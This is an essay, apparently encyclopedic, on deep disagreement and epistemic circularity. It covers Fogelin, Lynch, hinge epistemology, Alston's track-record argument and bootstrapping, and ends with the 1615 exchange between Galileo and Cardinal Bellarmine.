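# Deep Disagreement, Circular Defences of Epistemic Principles, and Mutual Charges of Arrogance

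## What makes a disagreement deep

Philosophers call a disagreement deep when it lasts because the two sides trust different methods of finding out the truth. Philosophers of argument began writing about deep disagreement in the 1980s, philosophers of knowledge joined them later, and most of their examples come from religion, science and morality. When one side explains why anyone should trust its method, it usually relies on that same method. The other side tends to call this arrogance and to be accused of arrogance in return. Specialists still disagree about how many deep disagreements there are and whether reasoning can ever end one.

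Suppose two baseball fans disagree about whether Rod Carew or George Brett hit more triples last season. They can settle it by checking the record book. Now suppose a physicist and a man who consults an oracle disagree about whether a bridge will stand. The physicist offers a calculation, which the other man does not find convincing, and the other man offers the oracle's answer, which the physicist does not count as evidence. They have no shared source that could settle the question. Both cases go back to *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin 2005), an essay first published in 1985 that gave the subject its name. Fogelin took the oracle, though not the bridge, from *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notes.

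Unlike the other pair, the fans share an epistemic principle, which is a claim that some method or source of belief is reliable, or ought to be trusted, on some range of questions. An example is "official record books are reliable about past seasons." A disagreement is deep when it rests on a clash of basic epistemic principles, or of other commitments that frame a whole way of thinking, rather than on missing facts or mistakes in reasoning.

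Much of the literature on disagreement is about epistemic peers. Bondy and Godden (2021), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on disagreement, describe peers as people whom we respect intellectually and consider roughly as good as we are at forming accurate beliefs on the topic. Philosophers are interested in cases where peers have seen the same evidence and still reach conflicting views, which can happen over something as shallow as a restaurant bill. The physicist and the oracle's client may not be able to see each other as peers, since each thinks the other uses a bad method, although Martin Kusch argues in the same issue that a peer need not share all of one's certainties. Depth, for Bondy and Godden, is instead how far down two people have to go before they reach common ground.

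### Fogelin's claim

Fogelin began with a couple running errands. One explains his route by saying that he wants to pick up the fish last. The other answers that the grocery should come last, or the ice cream will melt. He objects that the traffic that way is terrible at this hour, and she replies that it is Saturday. Each remark works as a reason only because both people know the streets and prefer fresh fish to stinking fish, which neither needs to mention. Fogelin called an exchange "normal" when the parties broadly share beliefs, preferences and procedures for settling their differences. Consulting a record book is one such procedure. Somebody can show that a particular entry is wrong, but a person who objects to trusting record books at all gets no answer, because everyone else takes their reliability for granted.

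Fogelin concluded from this that argument becomes impossible to the extent that the shared background thins out. To argue is to produce grounds that compel the other person, and grounds compel only together with other things that both people accept. He held that without this background the conditions for arguing are absent, which he insisted is a stronger claim than that some arguments never get settled. In his view, people who keep using the vocabulary of proof are appealing to a common ground that does not exist. A deep disagreement arises from a clash of "framework propositions", and he answered "NONE" when he asked which rational procedures could resolve one.

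How heated a disagreement is has no bearing on whether it is deep. Even a disagreement that never ends is shallow if it continues only because one party is dense or pig-headed. For Fogelin, to call someone pig-headed is to say that he resists reasons that ought to compel him, and whose force he would admit if he had less at stake. An impartial onlooker could check whether this is so. In a deep disagreement the accusation has no basis, because both parties may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous and still disagree. It is harder to say whether a charge of arrogance needs common ground in the same way.

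Fogelin's examples were abortion and affirmative action. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate can agree about when the heartbeat begins, and even about the sanctity of life, and still disagree about whether a fetus is a person. Opponents of racial quotas assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that one social group can have a claim against another. Fogelin thought that identifying and debating these underlying assumptions would not resolve the disagreement, because each assumption is tied to other beliefs. The claim about the fetus, for example, rests on a belief about souls, a tradition of revelation, and faith, which all support one another. He added that deep disagreements need not be common.

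The journal that had printed the essay published several replies. Lugg's (1986) *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic* was subtitled "No Cause for Alarm". Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agreed with Fogelin that disagreements could be unresolvable, but thought that one could depend on a single proposition rather than a whole system. The most useful correction came from Turner and Wright (2005), who distinguished the modest claim that argument cannot resolve some disputes from the radical claim that these disputes cannot be rationally resolved at all. Fogelin's reasoning supports at most the modest claim. For instance, two people who discover that argument cannot settle their dispute might both find it rational to suspend judgement, and then they would no longer disagree. Fogelin's examples are also open to doubt. Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically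 Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, observes that the two sides on abortion or quotas can plausibly appeal to more basic moral principles they share.

### Lynch's four conditions

Fogelin's term "framework proposition" is too loose to settle easily whether a given dispute is deep. Michael Lynch's *Epistemic circularity and epistemic disagreement* (2010) is more exact. It considers only disputes over epistemic principles and gives four conditions for a deep one, which Melchior quotes in full.

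Lynch called the first one *commonality*, meaning that the parties share an epistemic goal. The physicist and the oracle's client must both want the truth about the bridge. This excludes people with different goals. If the client visits the oracle for comfort, or because his family always has, he and the physicist are not giving rival answers to the same question.

*Competition* requires that the parties' principles pick out different methods as the most reliable in the same domain, and that those methods can produce incompatible beliefs about it. This excludes a division of labour, as when a village asks the oracle about marriages and the engineer about bridges, and a preference between two methods whose results could never conflict.

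*Non-arbitration* requires that the parties share no further epistemic principle that would settle the disagreement. Most disagreements about method fail this condition. Two doctors who favour different blood tests disagree about an epistemic principle, but if both accept that a tissue sample shows who was ill, they can check the blood tests against the samples. Lynch later called most disagreements over epistemic principles "relatively shallow" because, given enough time, the parties could appeal to principles they share (quoted in Arroyo 2024, *What are Deep Disagreements?*).

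The last condition is *mutual circularity*. The principles at issue can be supported only by epistemically circular arguments, which rely on a source of belief to justify their premises about that same source. This excludes disputes in which only one party can support its method on independent grounds.

Together, the conditions are stricter than they look, and Wittgenstein's example of the man who consults an oracle may not meet them, because Wittgenstein did not say how the man would respond to a test. Suppose the physicist proposes that they write down both sets of predictions for fifty bridges and count the failures. If the man accepts the count as a fair test, they share a principle that can settle the dispute, and their disagreement was never deep. It is deep only if he refuses the test or holds that the oracle must also decide what counts as a failure.

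Non-arbitration is also the most disputed of the four. Ranalli (2018), in *What is Deep Disagreement?*, objects that it makes deep disagreements irresolvable by definition, when philosophers are still trying to find out whether they can be resolved. He adds that "rationally irresolvable" might mean at least three things: that no attitude the parties epistemically ought to take would end the dispute, that there is no sensible practical way to end it, or only that no exchange of arguments will end it. Melchior sees no reason why a theory of deep disagreement should not say whether such disagreements can be resolved, since that is the central question in this literature. Ranalli's position seems stronger, if only for a practical reason. If non-arbitration is part of the definition, nobody can call a dispute deep before showing that the parties share no principle that would settle it, and it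 is hard to know when one has searched long enough.

### Principles or hinges

Without non-arbitration, Lynch's approach becomes what Ranalli calls the fundamental epistemic principle theory, which holds that deep disagreements are disagreements over fundamental epistemic principles. A principle is fundamental when every epistemic reason for it presupposes it. The usual candidates are principles about sense perception, deduction and induction.

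On the rival theory, which comes from Wittgenstein, deep disagreements are disagreements over hinge commitments, certainties that people take for granted when they give and weigh reasons. The metaphor is of a door, which can turn only if its hinges stay in place. Typical examples are that there is an external world, that the Earth has existed for more than a few minutes, and that memory and the senses are reliable. Several of these are themselves epistemic principles, so the two theories agree about many cases. They differ over hinges that are not about methods, and over the attitude people take to their hinges.

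To compare these theories, Ranalli asked what any theory of deep disagreement should explain. He took as his base case two neighbours, a young-Earth creationist and an atheist, and identified four features of their dispute: they really do disagree, each thinks he is giving reasons, the dispute spreads to related questions, and it persists. A theory should also identify what the parties disagree over and what attitude they take to it.

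Both theories can accommodate the way deep disagreements spread fairly easily. Two people may disagree about the age of a rock because one goes by its minerals and the other by where it lay, and the disagreement may go no further. But they may also be arguing about the rock because they disagree about the age of the Earth, in which case the dispute soon extends to radiocarbon dating, fossils and the honesty of geologists. Ranalli calls the dispute over the rock in the second case an indirect deep disagreement.

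Persistence is more revealing. If one diner thinks the bill is $20 and the other thinks it is $22, they check it again and one of them finds his mistake. The two neighbours still disagree after going over their reasons again. A defender of the principle theory can explain this by saying that the best reasons on each side are circular, so they beg the question against the other. But some philosophers think that fundamental principles have another kind of support. Donald Davidson, for example, argued that nobody could interpret other speakers without justification for trusting what they say. Ranalli grants that such an argument should in principle be available to both sides, but answers that ordinary disputants have never heard of it.

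How a hinge theorist can explain the persistence of deep disagreements depends on their view of hinges. Duncan Pritchard holds that hinges cannot be rationally evaluated at all. This implies that deep disagreements persist, but only because exchanging reasons was hopeless from the beginning, and Ranalli thinks that pessimism should be argued for rather than assumed. Pritchard himself does not accept the bleak consequences. In *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, he addresses the worry that such disputes lead to relativism and argues that a properly understood hinge theory shows how to respond to them rationally. Crispin Wright holds that people have a default right to trust their hinges without evidence. On his view, a dispute might persist because hardly anyone can work out where that right comes from.

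The hinge theory is weakest at explaining why people in deep disagreements give reasons. Creationists and their opponents both offer plenty of what they take to be evidence. If their hinges are beyond the reach of reasons, or rest on an entitlement that has nothing to do with evidence, both sides are mistaken about what they are doing, and the theorist has to explain why so many people make this mistake. On the principle theory, they really are giving reasons, though circular ones. Some hinge theorists also have trouble explaining the two sides' attitudes, because they treat hinges as rules that are neither true nor false. It is hard to see how one person could believe such a rule and another disbelieve it.

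The principle theory has trouble accounting for the variety of deep disagreements. Imagine two people who agree that moral intuition is the way to find out moral truths, but disagree about whether persons have moral status because their intuitions differ. Their disagreement looks as deep as any, yet it isn't about a principle concerning sources. One could widen the theory to cover fundamental normative principles of every sort, and Ranalli (2020), in *Rationally Maintaining a Worldview*, repeats his view that Lynch's account needs widening in that direction. But a moral principle may simply strike one person as self-evident and another as false, and then we can no longer identify it as fundamental by the circularity of its defence. Metaphysical disputes, such as whether there is a physical world, would still need separate treatment. The hinge theory easily accommodates all these cases, since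 any sort of claim might serve as a hinge.

Ranalli concluded that the principle theory does better on his tests overall, but that neither theory is adequate. His later survey with Lagewaard, *Deep Disagreement (Part 1)* (2022), introduces a hybrid of the two. The principle theory's narrowness matters little for disputes about matters of fact, such as the age of the Earth or the safety of a bridge, because the parties can usually say which source they trust and which they do not. The hinge theory still has defenders. *Belief beyond reason* (2025) traces deep disagreements to diverging hinges and reports that theorists agree such disagreements are widespread and persistent.

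### Three kinds of deep disagreement

Lynch's later work with Paul Simard Smith allows for more variety than his four conditions did. Smith and Lynch distinguish three kinds of disagreement, which Bondy and Godden summarise. In a principle-level disagreement, the parties dispute the truth of an epistemic principle, as the physicist and the oracle's client do. In a sub-principle disagreement, they accept the same general norm but specify it differently. For example, both may hold that one should believe recognised authorities, but one recognises the clergy and the other the geological survey. In a framework-level disagreement, they use words such as "evidence" and "justified" within different networks of concepts, so they mean different things by them and are not yet disputing the truth of the same claim.

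According to Smith and Lynch, the three belong together because in each, neither party can rationally persuade the other by epistemic reasons alone. Rational persuasion here means changing someone's mind with considerations she could recognise as reasons, given her own principles. They think people may still find rational ways to live with such disagreements or work around them.

The sub-principle kind is the least secure. "Believe the clergy about the age of the Earth" is itself a specific epistemic principle, so a dispute over authorities could equally count as principle-level. The category also includes trivial cases. Two people who see the same patch of paint in different light, one as red and the other as orange, share the norm that one should trust one's eyes but apply it differently. Their disagreement ends when one of them goes to stand where the other is. A disagreement over authorities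 is harder to resolve than this only if the parties have no comparable way of changing places. Wee (2025), in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, treats all deep disagreements as framework-level, holding that they are fundamentally disputes about what counts as good reasoning between people with radically different paradigms of some basic concept.

### Whether to keep the concept

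Lavorerio (2021), in *The Fundamental Model of Deep Disagreements*, treats principle theories and hinge theories as versions of a single faulty model, the "Fundamental Model". In this model, the disputants take opposite attitudes to the same proposition because of something more basic, whether a principle, a hinge or a trusted source. The two sides also have the same structure, so the Bible plays the same role for one side as the fossil record does for the other. Lavorerio asks whether the model fits the way people actually argue, whether it identifies a believable source for their disagreements, and whether it offers either a way to resolve them or a reason why they can't be resolved. She bases her answers to the first two questions on real disputes, which is unusual in this literature.

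One example is the 2014 debate at the Creation Museum in Kentucky between Bill Nye, a science communicator, and Ken Ham, a creationist author. Lavorerio reasons that if they had fundamentally disagreed about sources, Nye should have mainly attacked the authority of the Bible and Ham should have dismissed whatever contradicted it. Instead, Nye mostly set out the evidence for evolution, and Ham engaged with that evidence and reinterpreted it. Lavorerio thinks Ham would happily agree that the fossil record is a reliable guide to the distant past, though he denies that it supports an old Earth. She finds it hard to believe that two such practised arguers misjudged what divided them, as a defender of the model might claim.

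A better reply is that Ham, by her own account, reinterprets the evidence to fit his position. One would expect this from a man for whom scripture overrides everything else, especially in front of an audience that takes fossil evidence seriously. A debater's choice of topics is a poor guide to what his belief rests on. We would learn more from knowing whether any fossil could make Ham give up his belief in a young Earth.

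Lavorerio's other case is harder for the model. Michael Behe argued in *Darwin's Black Box* (1996) that some biological systems stop working when they lose any one part, so no simpler ancestor of them could have functioned and natural selection cannot have built them. Behe argues from laboratory evidence rather than scripture, and he and his critics both use inference to the best explanation. They agree about what the systems contain but disagree about how convincing the evidence is for a working ancestor. Lavorerio finds no clash of epistemic principles or of hinges here. "A designer of nature is not a scientific hypothesis" is not a hinge for the Darwinian side, because some Darwinians, including theistic evolutionists, do not hold it. Behe assumes that evolution works by adding parts to organisms that already perform the same function, but this assumption is too specific to be a hinge.

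A defender can answer that the dispute over Behe is not deep. Lavorerio anticipates this answer and replies that a theory is worse if it leaves out a paradigm case. But ordinary scientific disputes also involve shared methods, agreed facts and different assessments of the evidence, and Fogelin had already warned against mistaking a bitter dispute for a deep one. Her objection therefore depends on who decides which cases are paradigms.

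Melchior thinks no theory of deep disagreement can be right or wrong, because there is no common understanding of the term to test it against. Knowledge and truth are everyday concepts, so an example that any competent speaker would recognise can refute a bad definition of them, whereas "deep disagreement" is a technical phrase that Fogelin introduced by stipulation. Even the stock examples have changed. Fogelin's were abortion and quotas, Richard Feldman had deep philosophical questions in mind, and most authors now use creationists and conspiracy theorists. The phrase can also mean either a disagreement that goes deep or a disagreement about deep matters. Melchior would drop it and have philosophers study disagreement over hinges and disagreement over epistemic principles under their own names. He would also have them develop a theory of rationally irresolvable disagreement, which he attempts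 in *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*. He allows there that such a theory might supplement theories of deep disagreement instead of replacing them.

Melchior also considers the defence that his opponents may be trying to explain something Fogelin noticed, rather than analysing a concept. Fogelin noticed that people keep trying to persuade each other by argument even when they lack the shared background that argument needs. On this defence, the two theories are rival accounts of what is missing. Melchior answers that different things might be missing in different cases, and then the theories are not rivals. Defenders can accept this and still speak of deep disagreement, just as doctors still spoke of fever after learning that infections and autoimmune diseases both cause it. A stipulated definition cannot misdescribe a common concept, so it should be judged by whether it is useful.

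Arroyo gives some reason to think that it is, provided one separates two ideas that Fogelin ran together. On what Arroyo calls the logical model, the parties hold clashing "ultimate" beliefs, which no sound reason can support or undermine. On the dialectical model, every belief is open to reasons, but the parties' systems of belief are so different that neither can accept the other's reasons. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to go on talking, because no new reason could help with an ultimate belief, whereas a lack of mutually acceptable reasons may pass as the parties' other beliefs change. Arroyo places the difficulty that Lynch found in circular defences on the dialectical side, because each party has reasons but an opponent who rejects the source cannot accept them. Depth on this model can come in degrees. A physicist and an oracle's client who agree on nothing about oracles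 may still both trust their eyes, their memories and their arithmetic.

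## How we defend our trust in the senses

The physicist and the oracle's client both trust their eyes, and hardly anyone would ask either to defend this. If asked, they would find it hard to answer without relying on their eyes again. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it ridiculous to use a faculty to establish its own reliability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that he compared it to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him, when an honest man and a liar would both say yes. Yet it is hard to see how else we could defend the senses, and few people conclude that we should stop trusting them.

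### The track-record argument

The American philosopher William Alston gave this problem its modern name in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). By calling sense perception reliable, he meant that it tends to give us true beliefs about our immediate surroundings in the kinds of situation we normally find ourselves in. It need not do so in a world run by a deceiving demon. The simplest way to support the claim is to look at past results. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, set out the argument in five steps. For a woman checking her own senses, they go roughly like this:

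1. On many varied occasions, her senses indicated that something was so, for example that a goldfinch was outside the kitchen window.
2. On each of those occasions, it was so.
3. So, on each occasion, her senses indicated something and it was so.
4. So her senses were accurate on all those occasions.
5. So her senses are reliable about her immediate surroundings.

Step 3 only joins the two premises, step 4 restates the result, and step 5 generalises from a sample, as inductive arguments do. She can know step 1 by remembering what her experiences were like. The problem is step 2, because she can know that there really was a goldfinch outside only if she or somebody else perceived it.

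Alston considered several ways around this. A second observer would also have to rely on the senses. A camera could record the view from the window, but somebody would have to look at the photographs, and if a machine analysed them, somebody would have to read its output. He also imagined a science of ecology so advanced that it could infer the goldfinch's presence from other facts, much as astronomers worked out where Neptune was before anyone had seen it. But ecologists would need observations to develop that science and more observations to apply it to this garden.

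Less direct arguments have the same problem. By relying on our senses we make successful predictions and gain some control over events, and independent observers usually agree about what is in front of them. Alston accepted that all this looks like evidence of reliability. But we have to look to find out that a prediction came true, and listen to other observers to find out that they agree with us. He left open that someone might give a successful non-circular argument for the senses from premises known by pure reason, as Descartes had tried to do. He called a source of belief *basic* if any otherwise cogent argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source. He thought it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are basic too.

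The track-record argument differs from an ordinary circular argument. An argument is logically circular when its conclusion is also one of its premises, as in "the senses are reliable, therefore the senses are reliable". Such an argument is valid but pointless, because anyone entitled to the premise already has the conclusion. Steps 1 and 2 do not include the claim that the senses are reliable, but the woman takes it for granted in practice each time she looks up and believes that there is a bird outside, even if she has never put the principle into words.

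Alston called this epistemic circularity because it comes from the situation of the person using the argument, not from the argument's form. Creatures with some other way of learning about goldfinches could use the same five steps without circularity. Lynch and Silva therefore define an argument for the reliability of a source as epistemically circular for a particular person if she believes at least one of its premises as a result of using that source, and would not have been justified in believing it otherwise.

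### Why Alston thought the argument can work

One might conclude that the argument is worthless. If the woman is justified in believing step 2 only because she is already justified in believing her senses are reliable, the argument adds nothing to the justification she had. If every argument for the reliability of the senses is like this one, and she needs such an argument before she may trust them, she is never justified in believing anything she sees.

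Alston answered that she does not need it. On his view, she is justified in believing that there is a goldfinch outside if she believes it because it looks to her as if there is one, and she has no overriding reason to think otherwise. Her senses must in fact be reliable, but she need not have a justified belief that they are. A four-year-old who sees the bird can be justified in the same way without having wondered about eyesight. So the woman can have justified beliefs about goldfinches before she has any about her senses in general, and she can then use the five steps to gain a justification for step 5.

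Alston rejected the extra requirement, arguing that it leads to a regress. Suppose that its looking to someone as if there is a bird is not enough to justify her belief that there is one, and that she must also justifiably believe that such appearances are generally accurate. By the same reasoning, the appearance and this further belief would not be enough together. She would also have to justifiably believe that beliefs formed on this richer basis are generally true, and so on without end. At some point, simply meeting a condition has to be enough, and Alston thought that it might as well be enough at the outset.

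If she notices that the argument is circular, she may lose confidence in it. Alston held that she has still justified her belief by going through the steps, as long as her senses are reliable and the induction is sound.

Alston did think that circularity rules out what he called fully reflective justification. A belief has this only if someone has shown that it is justified, that every premise used to show this is justified, and so on until no question is left. To do this, the woman would soon have to show that believing one's eyes is a way of being justified. On Alston's view, that includes showing that eyes are reliable. Since this is what she set out to show, her argument becomes logically circular. He compared this to tying things down with rope: we can tie down any belief as firmly as we like, but we cannot also tie down the rope, and the rope that holds that rope. He considered this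 a lesson in intellectual humility but not a reason for scepticism, since a person can be justified without having shown that she is.

### The crystal ball and the fuel gauge

A fortune-teller could use the same five steps. She asks her crystal ball fifty questions, consults the ball again to see whether its answers were true, finds that they were, and concludes that the ball is reliable. Alston raised this case himself in *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993). On his theory, the argument of the woman at the window succeeds, but the fortune-teller's fails because crystal balls are not reliable and her premises are therefore not justified. But he admitted that this answer offers "a stone instead of bread". People who ask whether a source is reliable want to know which sources to trust. It does not help them to hear that perception can be used to prove its own reliability if it is reliable,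 because the same is true of the crystal ball.

This can look like a retreat from Alston's earlier claim that circular arguments can show a source to be reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he needed two senses of "show". A person shows something in the epistemic sense when she has a good argument for it from justified premises. To show it in the dialectical sense, she needs an argument that her audience takes to be sound. The woman at the window can show in the epistemic sense that her senses are reliable, but not in the dialectical sense to anyone who distrusts the senses. Alston was presumably using something closer to the dialectical sense when he wrote, in a reply to critics, that we are unable to show satisfactorily that any of our basic sources is reliable.

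Many philosophers think the fault is worse than a failure to convince. Jonathan Vogel (2000) described a driver called Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge indicates. The gauge is reliable, but, as Titelbaum presents the case in *Tell Me You Love Me*, she has no justification for believing either that it is or that it isn't. When it reads "full", she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, and from these beliefs she concludes that the gauge was right. After doing this on many days, she infers that the gauge is reliable.

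Vogel called this bootstrapping and used it as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge and induction are all reliable, so a reliabilist must approve of every step, even though Roxanne never compared the gauge with anything else. Vogel concluded that reliabilism is false. Richard Fumerton had already drawn a similar conclusion, and called the attempt to justify perception by perception "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity".

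Stewart Cohen (2002) argued that the problem affects many more theories than reliabilism. If a theory lets us gain knowledge from a source before we know that the source is reliable, it makes the source's reliability too easy to learn, since we can collect some of that knowledge and reason as Roxanne did. One remedy is to require that we know a source is reliable before we can learn anything from it. But we could learn that it is reliable only by knowing some truths, from this source or from another, and the other source would have to meet the same requirement. Since we have a limited number of sources, we would eventually come back to one we had already used, and we would know nothing. The ancient sceptics knew this as the problem of the criterion.

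Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, presents a dilemma. If it takes little to be justified in believing the premises, then a crystal ball's own predictions can be used to show that it is reliable, and Roxanne's method works. If it takes prior evidence that the source is reliable, the argument becomes logically circular. Crispin Wright proposes that we have a default right to trust our sources without evidence. This would stop the regress, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy it may not rule out bootstrapping, because someone with that right could still use the track-record argument to gain evidence for its conclusion. The encyclopedia adds that most philosophers, if forced to choose, would probably rather make knowledge too easy than impossible.

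Some circular tests are better than others, and Roxanne's is among the worst. She took her belief about the tank from the gauge, so the two could never disagree. In Sosna's opening example, a person sees a mug, concludes that her eyes are working, then does the same with a clock. Her test is no better. Alston, by contrast, imagined a sample in which 97% of the perceptual beliefs turned out to be true. That figure makes sense only if a later look can contradict an earlier one, as when the goldfinch turns out to be a yellow leaf. People do discover by looking at an eye chart that their eyesight has got worse. The woman's senses will always get a perfect score if her only ground for step 2 is the glimpse she reports in step 1, but they could fail if she uses a second look, her sense of touch or a friend's report.

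*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* draws the line in a similar place. It holds that using a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability is foolish, and that believing a witness is reliable solely because he says so is dogmatic. But it also holds that judging a witness by a rich body of his own testimony need not be vicious, if one does it critically. For example, a lawyer who cross-examines a witness for two days may catch him contradicting himself.

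Even a test that could have failed can miss systematic errors. Alvin Goldman suggested that if vision were unreliable, its errors might well be random, in which case it would give us many inconsistent beliefs and we would notice. But if its errors were systematic, these contradictions would not appear, and we would go on believing that our eyes were reliable.

### When the source is already in doubt

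Michael Bergmann thinks that whether a circular argument is acceptable depends on the state of mind of the person using it. In *Epistemic Circularity: Malignant and Benign* (2004) and later work, he argued that the circularity is malignant if the person doubts, or ought to doubt, the source of belief being defended, and benign otherwise. If a man believes that his colour vision is faulty, or has considered the question and suspended judgement, his doubt undermines every belief he has formed by looking at colours. He therefore cannot restore his confidence by checking some of those beliefs against others. A man who has never had reason to doubt his colour vision still has justified beliefs about colours, and he can use them as premises in an argument that his colour vision is reliable.

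On this view, the fortune-teller's argument fails because she has ample reason to doubt crystal balls. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) defends a qualified version of a related claim, that asking a doubtful source about itself raises no special problem. If a witness's reliability is open to question, the reason not to take his word about it may just be that we should not take his word about anything.

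Roxanne is a harder case for Bergmann, because she does not doubt her gauge and nobody has challenged it. She just doesn't know whether it is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that his distinction cannot explain what is wrong with her reasoning. He could answer that she ought to doubt the gauge, since drivers know that gauges break and she could easily check this one by filling the tank. That seems right about gauges, but his answer then depends heavily on when a person ought to doubt a source, and the parties to a deep disagreement are unlikely to agree about that. In particular, it is unclear whether someone ought to doubt her source merely because she has met a person who rejects it.

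Lynch and Silva invented a story to test this. Susan forms beliefs about her surroundings as we do. Whenever it looks to Sally as if there is a lake, she believes that there is no lake and that she is in the Matrix, having a misleading experience of one. She always acts as if the lake were there, so she gets by well. When the two meet, they realise that at least one of their methods must be unreliable. Susan, who has read Alston, uses a track-record argument to justify trusting her senses. Then it occurs to her that Sally could use one too. Sally's errors, if they are errors, are systematic, so her record would look as good as Susan's. Troubled by this, Susan stops believing that her senses are reliable.

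Lynch and Silva argue that Alston's view creates a problem here. If he is right, Susan's argument still justifies her belief during the disagreement. She knows what argument she used and has reasons for thinking that such arguments work, so she also justifiably and blamelessly believes that she has justification. They think she is also blameless if she loses confidence once she has noticed what Sally could say. But then she is blamelessly refusing to hold a belief that she thinks is justified. Lynch and Silva regard this as a kind of epistemic hypocrisy, which is always blameworthy, so at least one of these assumptions is false. They do not claim to have refuted Alston, only to have shown that his view has more drawbacks than people had realised.

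Bergmann's distinction would offer a way out if Susan ought to suspend judgement about her senses, because her argument would then no longer justify anything. Lynch and Silva see no reason why she ought to. Sally cannot give her any reason to think that Sally's method is reliable, and Susan could have worked out long before that if her own method is reliable, any method that regularly contradicts it is not. If the mere possibility of such a rival required her to suspend judgement, so would the possibility that she is dreaming, and scepticism would follow. They also doubt that suspending judgement would stop her argument from justifying its conclusion. A careful scientist may withhold belief in his results until somebody confirms them, and still have justification for them.

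Alston offers his own solution, which seems preferable. He allowed that a person may justify a belief by a circular argument without being justified in thinking that she has done so. After learning about Sally, Susan could lose her justification for thinking that her own argument succeeded but still be justified in trusting her senses. She could then lose confidence without hypocrisy. On this reading, Susan is in a better position than Sally but cannot prove it.

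### What it takes to give someone a reason

Whether or not Susan's argument justifies her own belief, she cannot use it to persuade Sally rationally. Rational persuasion, unlike advertising or brainwashing, works by *giving* someone reasons. According to Lynch and Silva, one person gives another a reason for a belief if and only if the other would recognise it as a reason for her to hold that belief if she reasoned consistently from her own epistemic and logical principles.

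Suppose Anna shows a friend the railway timetable to convince him that the last train leaves at six. He refuses to believe it because he wants to stay longer. She has still given him a reason, because he trusts timetables and would see the point if he were thinking straight. If he sincerely believed that the railway prints false timetables, she would not have given him a reason, even if the timetable was accurate and she was fully justified in relying on it. Whether she has given him a reason depends on what follows from his principles, not on how stubborn he is or how good her evidence is by her own standards.

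Lynch and Silva use this definition to develop what they call the Challenge Argument. A fundamental epistemic principle is one about the reliability of a basic source. To defend such a principle against a challenger, a person has to give the challenger an epistemic reason for it, which requires showing the challenger that it is true. Only epistemically circular arguments could show this, and they give no reason to someone who is challenging the source. So nobody can defend a fundamental epistemic principle with epistemic reasons when it is challenged.

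The demand that she show the principle to be true is too strong, since people often give each other reasons that fall well short of proof. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that if all support for a basic source comes from that source, someone who rejects the source altogether will not recognise even weak support for it. It matters more whether the challenger really does reject the source altogether, because a person who rejects oracles but trusts her eyes can still learn something about oracles from a count of fallen bridges.

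In 1986 Alston distinguished two kinds of doubter. One goes on using her eyes but wonders whether it is rational to do so, as Descartes did. Alston thought that she could properly use the track-record argument to reassure herself, because she already accepts in practice what the argument requires her to accept. The other rejects the senses even in practice, and the argument is useless against him. By 2006 Alston was less hopeful about the first doubter. He conceded that someone who is unsure whether her senses are reliable and wants to find out gets no help from hearing that a circular argument can show that they are reliable if they are.

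Probably no one rejects the senses in practice, and Alston added "if there be such" when he mentioned this sceptic, so our inability to answer him matters very little. It matters more when people really do reject each other's sources, and each side may be able to defend its own source by relying on it. Lynch and Silva deny that their argument supports any interesting scepticism, since people can be justified in beliefs they cannot defend to others. Their concern is civility. We need not answer everyone who questions our moral principles, but members of a civil society have to think that they could sometimes answer, and Lynch and Silva hold that the same is true of epistemic principles when a practical decision depends on them. The physicist may be fully justified in trusting his calculation, but a town council deciding whether to open the bridge will want reasons its members can recognise.

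## Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine

In 1615 the Catholic Church was deciding whether its members could hold that the earth moves around the sun. Galileo Galilei, who had announced his first telescope discoveries five years earlier, wanted the Church to allow it. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the leading theologian in Rome and an influential member of the Inquisition, thought this very dangerous. Philosophers often use their dispute as a real example of two people with rival ways of finding the truth, one trusting the telescope and the other the Bible. Both men wrote down their reasons, so we can check how well this description fits.

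### What each man counted as evidence

Nicolaus Copernicus published his theory that the earth circles the sun in 1543. Most astronomers of the time doubted that they could ever discover the true arrangement of the heavens, because several mathematical models fitted the same observations. In 1610 Galileo found that Venus has a full cycle of phases, like the moon, which indicated that it circles the sun. This counted heavily against the old system of Ptolemy, in which everything circles the earth, but it did not show that the earth moves. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021) explain in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo* that the phases fitted equally well with Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles a stationary earth.

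Paolo Foscarini, a Carmelite friar who defended Copernicus, asked Bellarmine for his opinion. Bellarmine replied on 12 April 1615, in the *Letter to Paolo A. Foscarini, on Galileo's Claim in favor of Heliocentrism*. He saw no danger in saying that the assumption of a moving earth "saves the appearances" (fits what we see in the sky) better than its rivals do, and he thought this was all a mathematician needed. But he objected to affirming that the earth really moves, because this would make Scripture false.

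Bellarmine then reminded Foscarini that the Council of Trent had forbidden anyone to interpret Scripture against the consensus of the Holy Fathers, the early Christian writers whom the Church treated as authorities. According to Bellarmine, they all took the passages about the sun's motion literally. He also rejected the reply that astronomy is not a matter of faith. He held that everything in the Bible is a matter of faith because of who is speaking, even when the topic is not, so that it would be heretical, for example, to deny that Jacob had twelve children.

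Bellarmine conceded in his last point that if there were a "true demonstration" that the earth circles the sun, the Church would have to reinterpret the scriptural passages with great care, and admit that it had not understood them rather than call a demonstrated truth false. But he would not believe that such a demonstration existed until someone showed it to him. He argued that showing that the theory saves the appearances does not show that it is true, and that in case of doubt one should keep to the Fathers' reading. He also appealed to ordinary experience, saying that a man on a ship sees the shore move away and knows that this is an illusion, but that nobody needs to correct the impression that the earth stands still.

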